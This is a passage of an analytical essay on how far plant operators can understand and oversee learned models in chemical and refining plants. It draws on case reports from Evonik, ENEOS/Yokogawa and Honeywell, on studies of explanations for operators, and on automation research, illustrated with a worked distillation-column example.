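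The interviewees worked mostly in health, farming, conservation and finance, and they described their own experience, so the 92 per cent is not a failure rate for industrial models. The newer interviews by Gopinath and colleagues are closer to industry but still mainly automotive. One of the 16 participants, who came from nine organisations, worked in industrial automation. Participants described defects that passed through several stages, each of which looked correct. They said separate teams owned the data sources, the models and the checks, and no role covered the chain connecting them. Some used a trained model to find errors in its own training data because there was too much for people to inspect. This catches many mistakes, but a model trained on a systematic error will tend to treat that error as normal.

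In process plants, Siang and colleagues list several sources of problems in estimators, including changes in the feed, blocked pressure connections, unflushed sample lines, and drifting laboratory equipment. They also cite a 2010 survey in Japan that found maintenance, ahead of accuracy, to be the most pressing problem with such estimators. This evidence doesn't give a rate either, but it shows that the routes by which cascades spread exist in ordinary plants.

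### Can historical data alone reveal the plant?

ITOT Insider's *Two Problems Standing Between You and Industrial AI at Scale* draws the sweeping conclusion from these gaps that it is "simply impossible" to understand the physical plant from historical data alone. It reports that companies have tried and failed, but the newsletter, which also sells training, doesn't name them.

The arithmetic above proves the claim for the column under perfect control with a fixed setpoint, but the claim is too strong as a general rule because real archives contain accidental experiments. Whenever the column's optimiser lowers the setpoint to save steam, the historian records a valve movement that the feed didn't cause. *An Algorithm for Finding Process Identification Intervals from Normal Operating Data* (Bittencourt, Isaksson and colleagues) presents a way to find stretches of ordinary operation that are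 informative enough to build a model from, and *Data Mining Techniques Applied to Historical Data of Industrial Processes* (Santo, 2020) has the same aim. Such stretches can show what the valve does, but only within the temperature range the plant has covered.

Known physics can supply part of what is missing. A hybrid model combines physical equations with quantities fitted to data. Suppose an engineer uses the valve's size and the heat carried by the steam to calculate that each point of opening adds 2 °C. Then d = 120 − 2u, so the valve record for the year of flat readings shows that d moved between 38 and 42. Finding that range requires both the physics and the record. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) states more generally that what anyone can learn from a plant under feedback depends on prior knowledge of the plant and its controller,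 and on whether somebody can vary the inputs.

But the physics has to match the actual plant. If the engineer takes the valve's size from a drawing that still shows the old valve, the calculation uses 1.5 °C per point and puts d between 58.5 and 61.5, and the flat readings don't reveal the mistake. The method also can't correct for a biased thermometer, since the record still yields only the sum of d and b. Tan and Hoffmann consider the combination of physics and learning promising but mostly academic, though the chemicals company Evonik already works with hybrid models.

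ITOT Insider also calls physics-informed models promising, but the gap it describes includes unwritten rules that experienced operators know and an energy balance can't supply. Interviews and better shift notes could supply some of them, so the gap depends partly on what the plant's staff choose to write down. The newsletter concludes that nothing can replace the human operator until someone closes the gap. That conclusion credits one person with too much knowledge, because an operator may know why the night shift runs the column warm but not that a technician recalibrated the thermometer last spring.

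## What learned models do in plants and what operators can find out about them

How much an operator needs to know about a learned model depends partly on what the model is allowed to do. An operator can ignore bad advice from a model, but if the model controls a valve, the operator has to notice a bad movement in time to stop it.

### From advice to direct control

Chemical Processing reported in November 2026 that Evonik Oxeno, a business of the chemicals company Evonik, was using learned models to advise operators in live operation at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. One application is a distillation process that separates 1-butene, a chemical raw material, from very similar molecules. The software recommends operating conditions within seconds, and operators review the recommendation before they change anything. Evonik is still developing a way to send the results to the control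 system automatically.

Evonik's engineers used simulated data to get around gaps in historical data, according to the company's magazine. They built a simulation from physics and measured material properties, checked it against the real plant, ran more than a million scenarios and trained the models on the results. This avoids relying on records from a well-controlled plant, which vary too little to be informative, but the models also learn any errors in the simulation.

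Evonik's researchers report that daily steam consumption fell by an average of 6 per cent after operators got the 1-butene dashboard in late 2024, while the product stayed within specification. This is a company figure from a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the plant may explain part of it. According to Evonik, plants like this often run with a safety margin on quality, and the models help operators find the best balance between purity and energy use.

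The imaginary column's optimiser makes the same trade, and a sensor fault does more harm when the margin is thinner. If the thermometer reads 3 °C too high, a setpoint of 120 °C gives 1.3 per cent impurity, but a setpoint of 118 °C gives 1.5 per cent. The result would be the same if the optimiser only recommended the lower setpoint and an operator typed it in.

At a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, a learned model moves valves itself. The plant makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, and belonged to the chemicals company JSR until April 2022, when the business became ENEOS Materials. Operators used to adjust two valves on one distillation column about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. They tried to keep the column's liquid level steady and the product pure while using as much waste heat as possible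 in place of steam. Changes in the weather kept making this harder, and conventional controllers had not solved the problem.

Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, trained a model for this job on a simulator by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a score for the results. Engineers then checked the model against past and live plant data and asked veteran operators whether its instructions made sense. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. The model then controlled the valves directly for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa (2022) reported that the product met its specification throughout and that people basically only had to monitor.

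In March 2023, after almost a year of further testing, Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the system. It claimed that the system used 40 per cent less steam than manual control, counting only the steam needed to maintain the liquid level. In 2026 an ENEOS manager told a Yokogawa customer conference that the model had been in routine use for more than four years without model-related problems. All these claims come from the two companies, and Yokogawa sponsored the article that reports the most recent ones. The length of the run is still persuasive, because a plant would be unlikely to keep a controller for four years if it often spoiled the product.

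The companies say more about what the model adjusts than about the measurements it uses. A professor who helped develop the algorithm mentions a large number of sensors, but neither press release lists them, so an outsider can't work out which instrument faults would cause the model to make errors.

Operators still monitor the column and can switch back to conventional control. Fixed rules limit what the model can do, and the plant's ordinary alarms and safety systems stay active. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, which was doing things with the valves that they had not thought of. They called even though the engineers had retrained the model whenever its behaviour was hard to explain. The operators could see that a valve movement was unusual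 but could not tell whether it was clever or faulty. By the same account, they are now comfortable with the model.

In June 2026 Honeywell introduced Experion Cognition, a control platform with AI agents that are meant to detect abnormal situations and resolve them for the operator. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) describes a live proof of concept at the petrochemicals company Borouge's complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. A Honeywell executive said that the product "brings autonomous control rooms into production". But according to the same announcement, Borouge still had to demonstrate the technology further and assess whether to extend it. As announced, the system was a trial, unlike the one in routine use at Yokkaichi.

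Honeywell also expects the platform to let each operator take on more of the plant and let less experienced operators run it as a veteran would. These are expectations rather than results, but if they are met, the operator will supervise more equipment and handle fewer of its faults personally.

### What makes a learned model hard to know

The column's estimator has two fitted numbers, the impurity at 120 °C and the change per degree. A small neural network with 20 inputs, two layers of 50 units and one output has 3,651. Each unit multiplies its inputs by different weights, adds the results and passes a transformed version of the total to the next layer. An engineer can print out all 3,651 numbers, but no single one has a plain meaning like "0.1 per cent per degree", and the network's behaviour depends on all of them together.

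*XAI for Operations in the Process Industry* (Kotriwala, Kloepper and colleagues, 2021) calls such models black boxes because they give almost no insight into how they reach a result. When one raises an alarm, somebody still has to check whether the problem is real, locate it and find its cause.

A learned model's errors can be hard to spot outside its training range. The estimator's unsupported figure for 135 °C would be 1.0 − 0.1 × 15 = −0.5 per cent impurity, which is impossible, so the operator would know something was wrong. A neural network trained on the same records might instead show 0.4 per cent, which looks reasonable but has no more support in the data.

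Drift can make a model wrong even within its normal range. Suppose deposits build up inside the column over a year and the column separates the mixture less well, so that a true 120 °C now leaves 1.3 per cent impurity. The estimator still shows 1.0 per cent. Because its formula hasn't changed, it would do just as well as before if an engineer retested it on the original data. Only new laboratory results would reveal the problem.

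The evidence from Yokkaichi on drift is mixed. Yokogawa says the model kept working as the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C over the year. In 2023 the company announced that the same model could stay in use after changes to the plant during a maintenance shutdown. But in a later account of the project, it said a new, more stable version went into use in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. Unless these were different shutdowns, the model may have stayed in use so long partly because engineers kept revising it.

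Another difficulty is that the inputs depend on one another. Suppose an engineer installs a second thermometer beside the column's first one and refits the estimator to use both readings, R₁ and R₂:

impurity = 1.0 − 0.05(R₁ − 120) − 0.05(R₂ − 120) per cent

As long as the thermometers agree, this gives the same answers as the original line. If the second thermometer later breaks, the engineer can't just delete its term, because the estimate would respond to temperature only half as strongly as it should. The weight on R₁ has to go back up to 0.1, although nothing about the first thermometer has changed. In 2015, Sculley and colleagues, engineers at Google, called this problem "changing anything changes everything". In a model with hundreds of inputs, replacing one sensor can mean refitting all the weights.

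### Two ways to explain an output

Kotriwala and colleagues point out that operators may switch off an advanced controller once they lose confidence in it. The researchers expect the same to happen to learned models that come without explanations. Most explanation methods add a separate account of each output without changing the model.

Feature importance scores each input by how much it contributed to the output. Suppose both of the column's thermometers read 118 °C. The two-thermometer estimator shows 1.2 per cent, which is 0.2 percentage points above its usual value. Each thermometer accounts for 0.1 points of the difference, so each scores 50 per cent. The scores describe the formula correctly, but the column has only one problem, which is that it is 2 °C too cool.

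The scores also depend on an arbitrary choice of weights. If two thermometers have always given the same reading, any pair of weights that adds up to 0.1 fits the records equally well. If the engineer's software had set the weights to 0.1 and 0, the estimates would be the same, but the scores would be 100 per cent and zero.

Real models are too complicated for this arithmetic, so popular methods such as SHAP and LIME vary the inputs and record how the output changes. Kotriwala and colleagues warn that changing plant signals one at a time creates combinations that could never occur. For example, two accurate thermometers in the same place would never read 118 and 135 °C at the same time. It is unclear how much this undermines the methods' scores.

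A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have led to a different output. Suppose the original estimator, with one thermometer, has a reading of 117.5 °C and estimates 1.25 per cent impurity, which is over the limit of 1.2 per cent. A counterfactual explanation would be that a reading of 118 °C would have brought the estimate down to the limit. This is more useful to an operator than a score because it gives the direction and size of the change needed. However, the change is in the reading, which can differ from the column's actual temperature. If the thermometer drifted upwards by half a degree, the estimate would fall as much as if the column had warmed by half a degree, but the product would be no purer.

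### How operators used the explanations

Few researchers have tested explanations on working control-room operators. *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models* (Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a test with 14 operators, eight from copper mining and six from pulp production. At the mine, a neural network forecast copper recovery from flotation, a process that uses froth to separate copper minerals from waste rock. At the pulp mill, it forecast the Kappa value, a measure of how much lignin remains in the pulp. A dashboard showed each forecast with feature-importance scores, the model's past accuracy and the sensor data.

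The researchers covered a forecast with a piece of paper and asked the operators to predict it from the explanations. Only 4 of 13 relied on the explanations. The others looked at the sensors they normally use and worked out where the process was heading. The exact proportion is uncertain because the paper reports this test for seven pulp operators and six mining operators, which doesn't match its own group sizes.

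That is a reasonable way to predict a good model's forecast, since a good forecast should match the real process. It fails when the model is wrong, which is when an operator most needs to understand the model. The dashboard's design may also have discouraged people from using the explanations. All eight mining operators had trouble finding the right information, and sensors they usually relied on were missing from the display.

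In interviews, the same operators showed more basic misunderstandings. Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, report that most of them thought the model adjusted the important features by itself to improve the results. A few thought it could act on the process directly. The model only made forecasts, so an operator who believed either might wait for a correction it could not make.

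Operators who knew less about AI also tended to read an important feature as a cause. Some were confused that Kappa was an important input for forecasting Kappa, although recent values of a quantity often help predict the next ones. Others mistook the bands showing the model's past accuracy for the limits within which the process should stay. The importance scores helped operators decide which sensors to look at first, but Zhang and colleagues concluded that feature importance was not enough on its own.

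A follow-up project, described in Zhang, Methnani and colleagues' *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries* (2025), added counterfactuals. The researchers first studied how ten operators at two Swedish pulp and paper plants solved problems. The operators plotted related measurements going back up to eight hours. If that didn't reveal the cause, they looked back weeks, months or a year for a similar situation to see what had worked then.

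The researchers designed their counterfactuals to fit this habit. The program found the five most similar past cases in which Kappa had stayed between 27 and 32, instead of calculating the smallest change that would fix a forecast. Five operators from one company tried it alongside feature importance. Four said the two together best helped them understand why the model had made its predictions. For deciding what to adjust, three preferred the counterfactuals alone and one preferred both.

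These are the preferences of five people, and some sensors in the prototype had the wrong names. The operators also asked for more context about the past cases, such as outside influences on the process, which the sensor data doesn't contain. A past case can show what an operator did and what happened next, but the same action might not work today.

*XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, by Dix, Koltermann and colleagues, reports what five operators at the Boxberg coal power station in Germany thought of a program that flags unusual plant behaviour. The program is a neural network that learned to reproduce normal signals, so a signal that it reproduces badly is probably abnormal. The explanation the operators rated highest on its dashboard was a chart of how much each signal contributed to the anomaly, which they said would help them decide where to send a field operator. All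 five wanted AI to alert them to anomalies but never to intervene by itself, whereas Honeywell's agents are meant to intervene by themselves.

These studies show what operators like and what they misread, but none measured whether explanations led to better decisions in a running plant. We can't assume that they do. Kotriwala and colleagues cite research in which a more transparent model made people worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. An operator responding to an alarm also has little time to read, and Kotriwala and colleagues knew of only one publication that had measured how long people take to understand an explanation.

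### AI advice in simulated emergencies

Experiments on AI advice have measured performance, mostly among students. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) used the simulated formaldehyde plant from Amazu and colleagues' alarm research. Of the 48 volunteers, mainly chemical engineering students, 25 had an AI adviser and 23 did not. Each person faced three emergencies: a failure of the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank, a failure of the tank's nitrogen supply, and the cooling-water fault that only a field worker could repair.

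The adviser combined a model of the plant's physics and probabilities with learned models that refined the first model's suggestions. If the physical model recommended a nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour, for example, a learned model might suggest 5.6. The program discarded any learned value outside the recommended range. According to *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), the adviser showed the participant the root cause of the predicted failure, even before an alarm, along with a short list of steps to follow.

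When the nitrogen supply failed, the adviser first diagnosed a faulty control valve. Ten seconds later, the readings still conflicted with that diagnosis, so it correctly diagnosed the supply failure and recommended the backup supply.

| Measure | Group with the AI adviser, compared with the group without |
|---|---|
| Speed and overall performance | Better in two emergencies, no significant difference in the cooling-water fault |
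| Awareness, from questions during the emergency | Lower |
| Awareness, from participants' own ratings afterwards | No significant difference |
| Overall workload | No significant difference |
| Frustration | Lower |

Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that the adviser reduced workload, but the evidence is thin. The overall workload score did not differ between the groups, and the difference in heart rate was only borderline significant. The improvement in performance is better supported, but it came from the two simpler emergencies and was not significant in the one with a flood of alarms.

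The drop in awareness is the most worrying result because it suggests that people followed the advice without keeping track of the situation, but the two groups may also have answered different questions. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes the larger experiment, with 92 people, on the same simulator. Participants without the AI had to say which alarm needed checking first and why, while the matching question for participants with the AI was about the AI system itself. The researchers scored the answers from 1 to 5. If Mietkiewicz and colleagues used the same questions, this may explain part of the difference in awareness.

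In the larger experiment, people with the AI rated the support from their procedures and alarms no differently from people who had the same on-screen procedures without the AI. The two papers probably share some participants, so they don't count as independent evidence.

Marking alarms by priority may have helped operators where the AI did not. In their later analysis of the larger experiment, Amazu and colleagues compared two groups without AI, one of which had its alarms marked by priority. In the cooling-water emergency, the group with prioritized alarms was less likely to let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm. The finding needs repeating, because this was one of 31 comparisons between the two groups, and chance alone would produce one or two significant results among that many. But someone facing dozens of alarms would plausibly benefit from knowing which one to deal with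 first.

### A readable model with a faulty thermometer

The column's original estimator is almost fully explainable because it is one line of arithmetic that an operator can check by hand.

In the earlier example, the thermometer reads 3 °C too high while the controller holds the reading at 120 °C. The estimate is fully explained by that reading and the line, which gives 1.0 per cent impurity at 120 °C. Feature importance attributes the whole estimate to the reading, and a counterfactual adds that the estimate would exceed the limit if the reading fell below 118 °C. These explanations are correct, but the product actually contains 1.3 per cent impurity. They cover only how the model gets from the reading to the estimate, so they don't reveal that the thermometer is measuring the column incorrectly.

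Knowing the formula does have one practical use, which is to show that the impurity estimate depends only on this thermometer. An operator who didn't know that might see a normal temperature and a normal impurity on the screen and take each as confirmation of the other.

A model with more inputs can make a faulty instrument harder to find. With the two-thermometer estimator, suppose that the controller uses the first thermometer, which reads 120 °C, 3 °C too high. The second thermometer correctly reads 117 °C. The estimate is 1.0 − 0 + 0.15 = 1.15 per cent, still under the limit. A feature-importance chart would correctly attribute the whole rise of 0.15 to the second thermometer. An operator who used the chart to decide where to send a technician, as the Boxberg operators hoped to do, would send them to the second thermometer, although the first is faulty.

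The useful clue is that two thermometers in the same place disagree by 3 °C, which the operator can see without any model.

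## What one person can know, and whether a simplified picture is enough

An operator can notice that two thermometers disagree only by looking at both and knowing that they should agree. Operators need practice to do this, and the psychologist Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation takes practice away from the people who have to step in when it fails.

### How monitoring erodes skill

She starts with manual control, citing studies in which process operators had to move a plant to a new operating level. Experienced operators did this smoothly with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones made the plant swing above and below the target. Physical skills fade without use, so a veteran who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner.

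Suppose the column's controller fails just as a warmer feed raises d from 40 to 43. The right response is to close the steam valve by 1.5 percentage points and wait. An operator who has forgotten how slowly the column cools sees little change after a few minutes and closes the valve further. The column gets too cold, the operator reopens the valve too far, and the temperature starts to swing. A sticking valve could cause the same swings, so, as Bainbridge points out, an operator in this position can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the adjustments were wrong.

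Diagnostic knowledge also fades when people don't use it often. Bainbridge argued that operators develop a working knowledge of a process only by acting on it and seeing the results. She worried that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later operators would not have. The butadiene plant at Yokkaichi may eventually face this problem, because someone hired since the learned model took over may never have worked the column's two valves by hand for a whole shift.

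An operator also needs to understand what the plant is doing now. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. They then had in mind a set of predictions and decisions rather than raw readings. An operator who has only been monitoring has to develop this understanding during an emergency, or act without it.

Checking the automation is also difficult. Owners install automatic control because it does the job better than a person, then ask a person to make sure it is working. If a computer uses more signals than a person can, and works faster, the operator can't follow each decision and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" where the owner had brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate.

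Bainbridge's paper is mainly an argument, and its evidence on manual skill compares experienced people with inexperienced ones. Measuring the loss of skill would require testing the same operators before and after years of monitoring. In the simulated formaldehyde plant, students who had an AI adviser showed lower awareness, which fits her argument, but this is weak evidence from a short experiment. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) cite Bainbridge among decades of research on similar problems and say that the conditions for effective human oversight of AI are still not understood. So the loss is plausible, but its size in an AI-enabled plant is unknown.

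Bainbridge also suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that is impossible, practise on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Plants that rarely need intervention may therefore have to spend the most on training.

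### Attention during quiet shifts and emergencies

Even a well-practised operator has limited attention. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that highly motivated people can't effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Plants therefore use alarms to draw attention to anything unusual.

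Alarms can overwhelm operators in an emergency. On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. By the official count, two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. If they had divided the alarms evenly, each would have had less than five seconds to read an alarm, decide what it meant and act, even if they had understood every component in the refinery.

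*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, lists failings that include too many alarms, attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down, and control-panel graphics that lacked the necessary overviews of the process. The problem with the graphics suggests the operators needed a better summary more than extra detail.

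### Why people overrate what they understand

People are also poor judges of what they know. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments on what they called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the method. Participants learned a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and used it to rate how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of the items, they then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how each worked, answered a question that tested their grasp of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. At the end they rated their understanding again.

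People rated their understanding higher before they tried to explain the items than afterwards. They also overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. If this carries over to industrial plants, operators will judge their operating knowledge, which is largely procedural, more accurately than their diagnostic knowledge.

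*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* offers the explanation that people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how short-range radio works. An operator who has corrected high impurity at the column hundreds of times by raising the setpoint may feel sure they understand purity control. Writing down each step between the steam valve and the impurity figure on the screen would show whether the operator knows that the figure comes from the thermometer.

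*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests another possible cause. People may believe they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI, and an operator with an AI adviser could make the same mistake about the plant. Household objects are very different from a refinery, though, where operators get regular feedback on at least the faults that recur. The experiments still give a plant manager a good reason to ask operators to explain a fault rather than ask whether they understand the system.

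### A picture with five levels

These limits would matter little if operators could work from a simplified picture. A driver can notice that a car is overheating and stop without knowing what the engine block is made of. Whether a simplified picture is enough for a plant operator depends on what it has to contain.

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen worked on this question at Risø National Laboratory, in a research programme that began with the reliability of nuclear plants. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, report that the group reviewed 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air accidents. The errors that caused them arose when people met unfamiliar situations that designers had not anticipated or could not have anticipated. The reviews covered only cases that ended badly, so they don't show how often operators coped with a surprise, but they do show why a display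 designed around a list of expected faults was not enough.

Rasmussen's answer was the abstraction hierarchy, which describes a plant at several levels, from its purpose down to its physical parts. Vicente and Rasmussen give five levels for process plants. The table shows these levels for the column, first in normal operation and then when the thermometer reads 3 °C too high and the controller holds the reading at 120 °C.

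| Level | Normal operation | Thermometer reads 3 °C high |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Impurity stays within 1.2%, with little steam | Impurity is 1.3% |
| Balances | Valve and feed account for the temperature: T = 2u + d | Valve and feed account for 117 °C, but the reading is 120 °C |
| Functions | The plant heats, separates, measures and controls | Heating and separation work, measurement doesn't |
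| Equipment | Valve, thermometer and controller do their jobs | The thermometer has a bias |
| Location and appearance | Each device has a known place | A technician goes to the thermometer's tray |

Moving up a level explains why something matters, and moving down explains how the plant achieves it. The steam valve matters because the column needs heat, and the column needs heat because the product has to be pure. An operator who sees that the balance has failed can work down to the equipment that might have caused it.

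The levels help with unexpected faults because a working plant obeys certain relationships, which Vicente and Rasmussen call constraints. For example, the heat entering the column must match the heat leaving it. A fault breaks at least one constraint, so the operator can look for a broken constraint without a list of every possible fault. In the table, the operator needs the balance and an independent figure for d from the feed instruments, but not the controller's code or the estimator's formula.

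### What experiments with these displays found

An ecological interface is a display that makes the levels visible. In *Supporting operator problem solving through ecological interface design*, Vicente, Christoffersen and Pereklita (1995) describe the principle as showing both the physical and the functional properties of a plant. They tested it in two experiments. *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* followed people for six months as they started up, tuned and shut down a simulated heating and pumping system and handled both routine and non-routine faults. One group had an ecological display, and the other had a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments.

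Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) wrote in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* that many laboratory studies had found that ecological displays improved performance. They thought the evidence was still too limited for a nuclear plant, so they tested six licensed crews from a working boiling-water reactor on a full simulator of that reactor. The ecological displays covered only the turbine side, which one person in each crew ran.

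Each crew used three kinds of display: computer versions of the plant's old wall panels, an improved version with some extra graphics and small trend charts, and the ecological displays. The plant's procedures covered the faults in three of the six scenarios. Experts wrote model solutions in advance, and one expert watched the operators and scored them from 0 to 3 on each item.

The ecological displays had a marked advantage only when operators were monitoring for unanticipated events before the first alarm. The experiment found no difference in the other tasks, including dealing with the same events after the alarm. So the displays helped operators notice that something was wrong, but there is no evidence that they helped operators fix it. The experiment had six turbine operators, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. The research programme that ran it also designed the displays,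 and the scoring depended on an expert's live observations.

All of this depends on the instruments. In *The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators*, Reising (1999) tested an ecological display on a simulated pasteurisation plant. The display appeared to help people diagnose faults when dedicated sensors supplied its higher-level information. When the program had to derive that information from measurements elsewhere in the plant, people still detected and reasoned about faults better than with a conventional display, but their diagnoses were less accurate. Averaged over all conditions, neither display was better for diagnosis or control.

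The column shows how derived information can mislead. Suppose it has no instruments on the feed, so the display calculates d from the temperature reading and the valve opening. If the thermometer reads 3 °C too high, the display gives d = 120 − 2 × 38.5 = 43. It then checks the balance, finds that 2 × 38.5 + 43 = 120, and reports no problem. This check can never fail, because the display uses the same balance to calculate d. An operator would see a warmer feed and a healthy column, and every level of the picture would agree.

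### What two theorems about control prove

Vicente and Rasmussen also appeal to two results from control theory that can seem to prove that whoever controls a complex system must understand all of it.

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out the law of requisite variety in the 1950s. Suppose a disturbance can take n different values, a regulator has m possible responses, and any one response gives a different outcome for each disturbance. Then the regulator can't reduce the number of different outcomes below n/m. This is because each response can produce a particular outcome for only one disturbance, so m responses can produce it for at most m disturbances. Covering all n disturbances therefore takes at least n/m outcomes.

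If the disturbance d at the column can be 38, 40 or 42, valve openings of 41, 40 and 39 per cent respectively give the same outcome, 120 °C. If the valve can only be at 40 or 39 per cent, there must be at least two outcomes, and the best available result is 120 °C in two cases and 118 °C in the other.

The law concerns how many responses a controller has, not how much it knows. An ordinary controller has enough responses to hold the column steady without any record of why d changed. Vicente and Rasmussen conclude that something has to deal with the complexity of the process, whether the designer, the machine or the operator. The law's condition also doesn't hold for some of the operator's most useful actions. For example, a single response, shutting off the steam, might make the column safe after any of fifty different faults.

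In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby published a theorem under the title *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. In the theorem, a regulator is good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. If a regulator sometimes chose actions with different outcomes in the same state of the system, it could make the outcome more predictable by favouring one of them. In the best regulator, all the actions used in a given state therefore lead to the same outcome, so a designer can keep one and discard the rest. The simplest of the best regulators has exactly one action for each state.

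By "model", the theorem means only that matching of actions to states. For the column, the model is u = (120 − d)/2, or a card with three lines pairing d = 38 with u = 41, 40 with 40, and 42 with 39. The card leaves out vapour, friction and the estimator. It doesn't even distinguish between causes of a change in d, since a warmer feed and a change in the returning liquid need the same valve opening if they have the same effect on the temperature.

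The theorem also doesn't require a good regulator to produce the desired outcome. A controller with a thermometer that reads 3 °C too high holds the column at exactly 117 °C however the feed varies. The controller is a good regulator in Conant and Ashby's sense because the temperature is perfectly predictable, even though all the product exceeds its impurity limit.

Neither result supports the premise that intervening requires knowing every component. They also don't prove that a simplified picture is enough for diagnosis. Both concern holding an outcome steady, while an operator looking for a fault has to distinguish causes that a regulator can treat as the same.

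### When a component stops matching the picture

Any simplified picture leaves out how each component works and keeps only what the component is supposed to do. For the column, the operator assumes that the thermometer reads the true temperature, the valve goes where the controller sends it, each percentage point of opening adds 2 °C, and impurity follows the estimator's line. While these assumptions hold, the operator can reason about the column without knowing how any of the devices work.

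A fault makes one of these statements false. At Milford Haven, a control valve was shut when the control system indicated that it was open. An operator who trusted the display could reason correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. Knowing that the indication could be wrong, and which other measurement would reveal the error, might have helped in a way that knowing the valve's metallurgy would not. For instance, if flow meters show liquid entering a vessel and none leaving, an outlet valve marked as open is probably closed.

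An operator therefore needs to know the assumptions behind the simplified picture and how to check them. The column has four, each with its own test, and the tests are a second thermometer, a look at the valve stem, a small step in the valve opening and a laboratory sample. A real plant has far more assumptions, but an operator can look up a test for one suspect component without memorising the others.

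People don't always make such checks, even when they can. In *Training Produces Suboptimal Adaptation to Redundant Instrument Failure*, Youmans and Ohlsson (2005) trained people to run a simulated machine with backup instruments. When an instrument failed, the trained operators switched to a worse decision rule instead of using the backups. Bainbridge had made a related complaint about training people to follow instructions and then relying on them to supply intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation.

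### What changes when some of the parts are learned

Operators could run conventional refineries without understanding every part because they worked from simplified pictures. That record is good evidence that one person doesn't need to know everything. But the parts of those plants mostly behaved as the operators pictured, which is harder to rely on with learned models. Gaube and colleagues list several ways AI adds to the older problems of automation, including opacity, dependence between systems, performance that changes over time, and shorter gaps between development and use. They are writing about AI in general, so the column is a useful check on whether these concerns apply to a plant.

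A learned model comes with fewer stated assumptions than a conventional controller. An engineer can write down the conditions under which a conventional controller works, such as an accurate thermometer and a valve that moves. The conditions for a learned model depend mostly on its training data. They are easy to state for the one-line estimator, whose records cover 118 to 122 °C, but harder for a network with 20 inputs. Even if an engineer sorts each input only into "low" and "high", there are 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations, and a year of readings taken every minute contains only 525,600 rows. Physics rules out most of the combinations, but nobody can easily list the possible ones that are missing from the records.

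Failures also become harder to recognise by physical sense. Any operator knows that more steam can't cool a column, and would reject a controller whose instructions assumed it could. The straight line fitted to the slow controller's records had a slope of −2 °C per point, which implied that more steam did cool the column. In a large network, the same error might affect the output only in certain conditions. The operators at Yokkaichi knew their column well but still had to phone about unfamiliar valve movements.

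Conventional software could also baffle operators, as the rule-based programs in urea plants did in the 1990s. A biased thermometer defies physical intuition as much as a bad weight in a model does. The difference between AI and conventional software is one of degree, and it is smallest when the AI is a simple model that only gives advice.

Retraining is a bigger change, because it can alter how a fault appears on the screen while normal operation stays the same. For example, the weights in the estimator with two thermometers can have any values that add up to 0.1. The table shows the estimates from three versions that fit the old records equally well.

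| Weights on the first and second thermometers | Both accurate, both read 120 °C | First reads 3 °C high: readings of 120 and 117 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.05 | 1.0% | 1.15% |
| 0.1 and 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0 and 0.1 | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| True impurity | 1.0% | 1.3% |

An operator who has worked with the evenly weighted version may have learned that an estimate of 1.15 per cent at a normal reading points to a faulty thermometer. If an engineer refits the model and the weights become 0.1 and 0, that sign disappears. The operator can still run the column as well as before, but some of what they know about diagnosing it is out of date, and nothing in a normal shift would reveal this.

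Changes to conventional equipment can cause similar trouble, and the Health and Safety Executive's list of failings at Milford Haven includes a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed. But somebody has to install a new valve or pipe, and an operator may see it. A refitted model can replace the old one overnight with the same name, screen position and normal readings, so the operator depends on the engineer who changed it to explain what is different.

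## How expertise is divided over the life of the system

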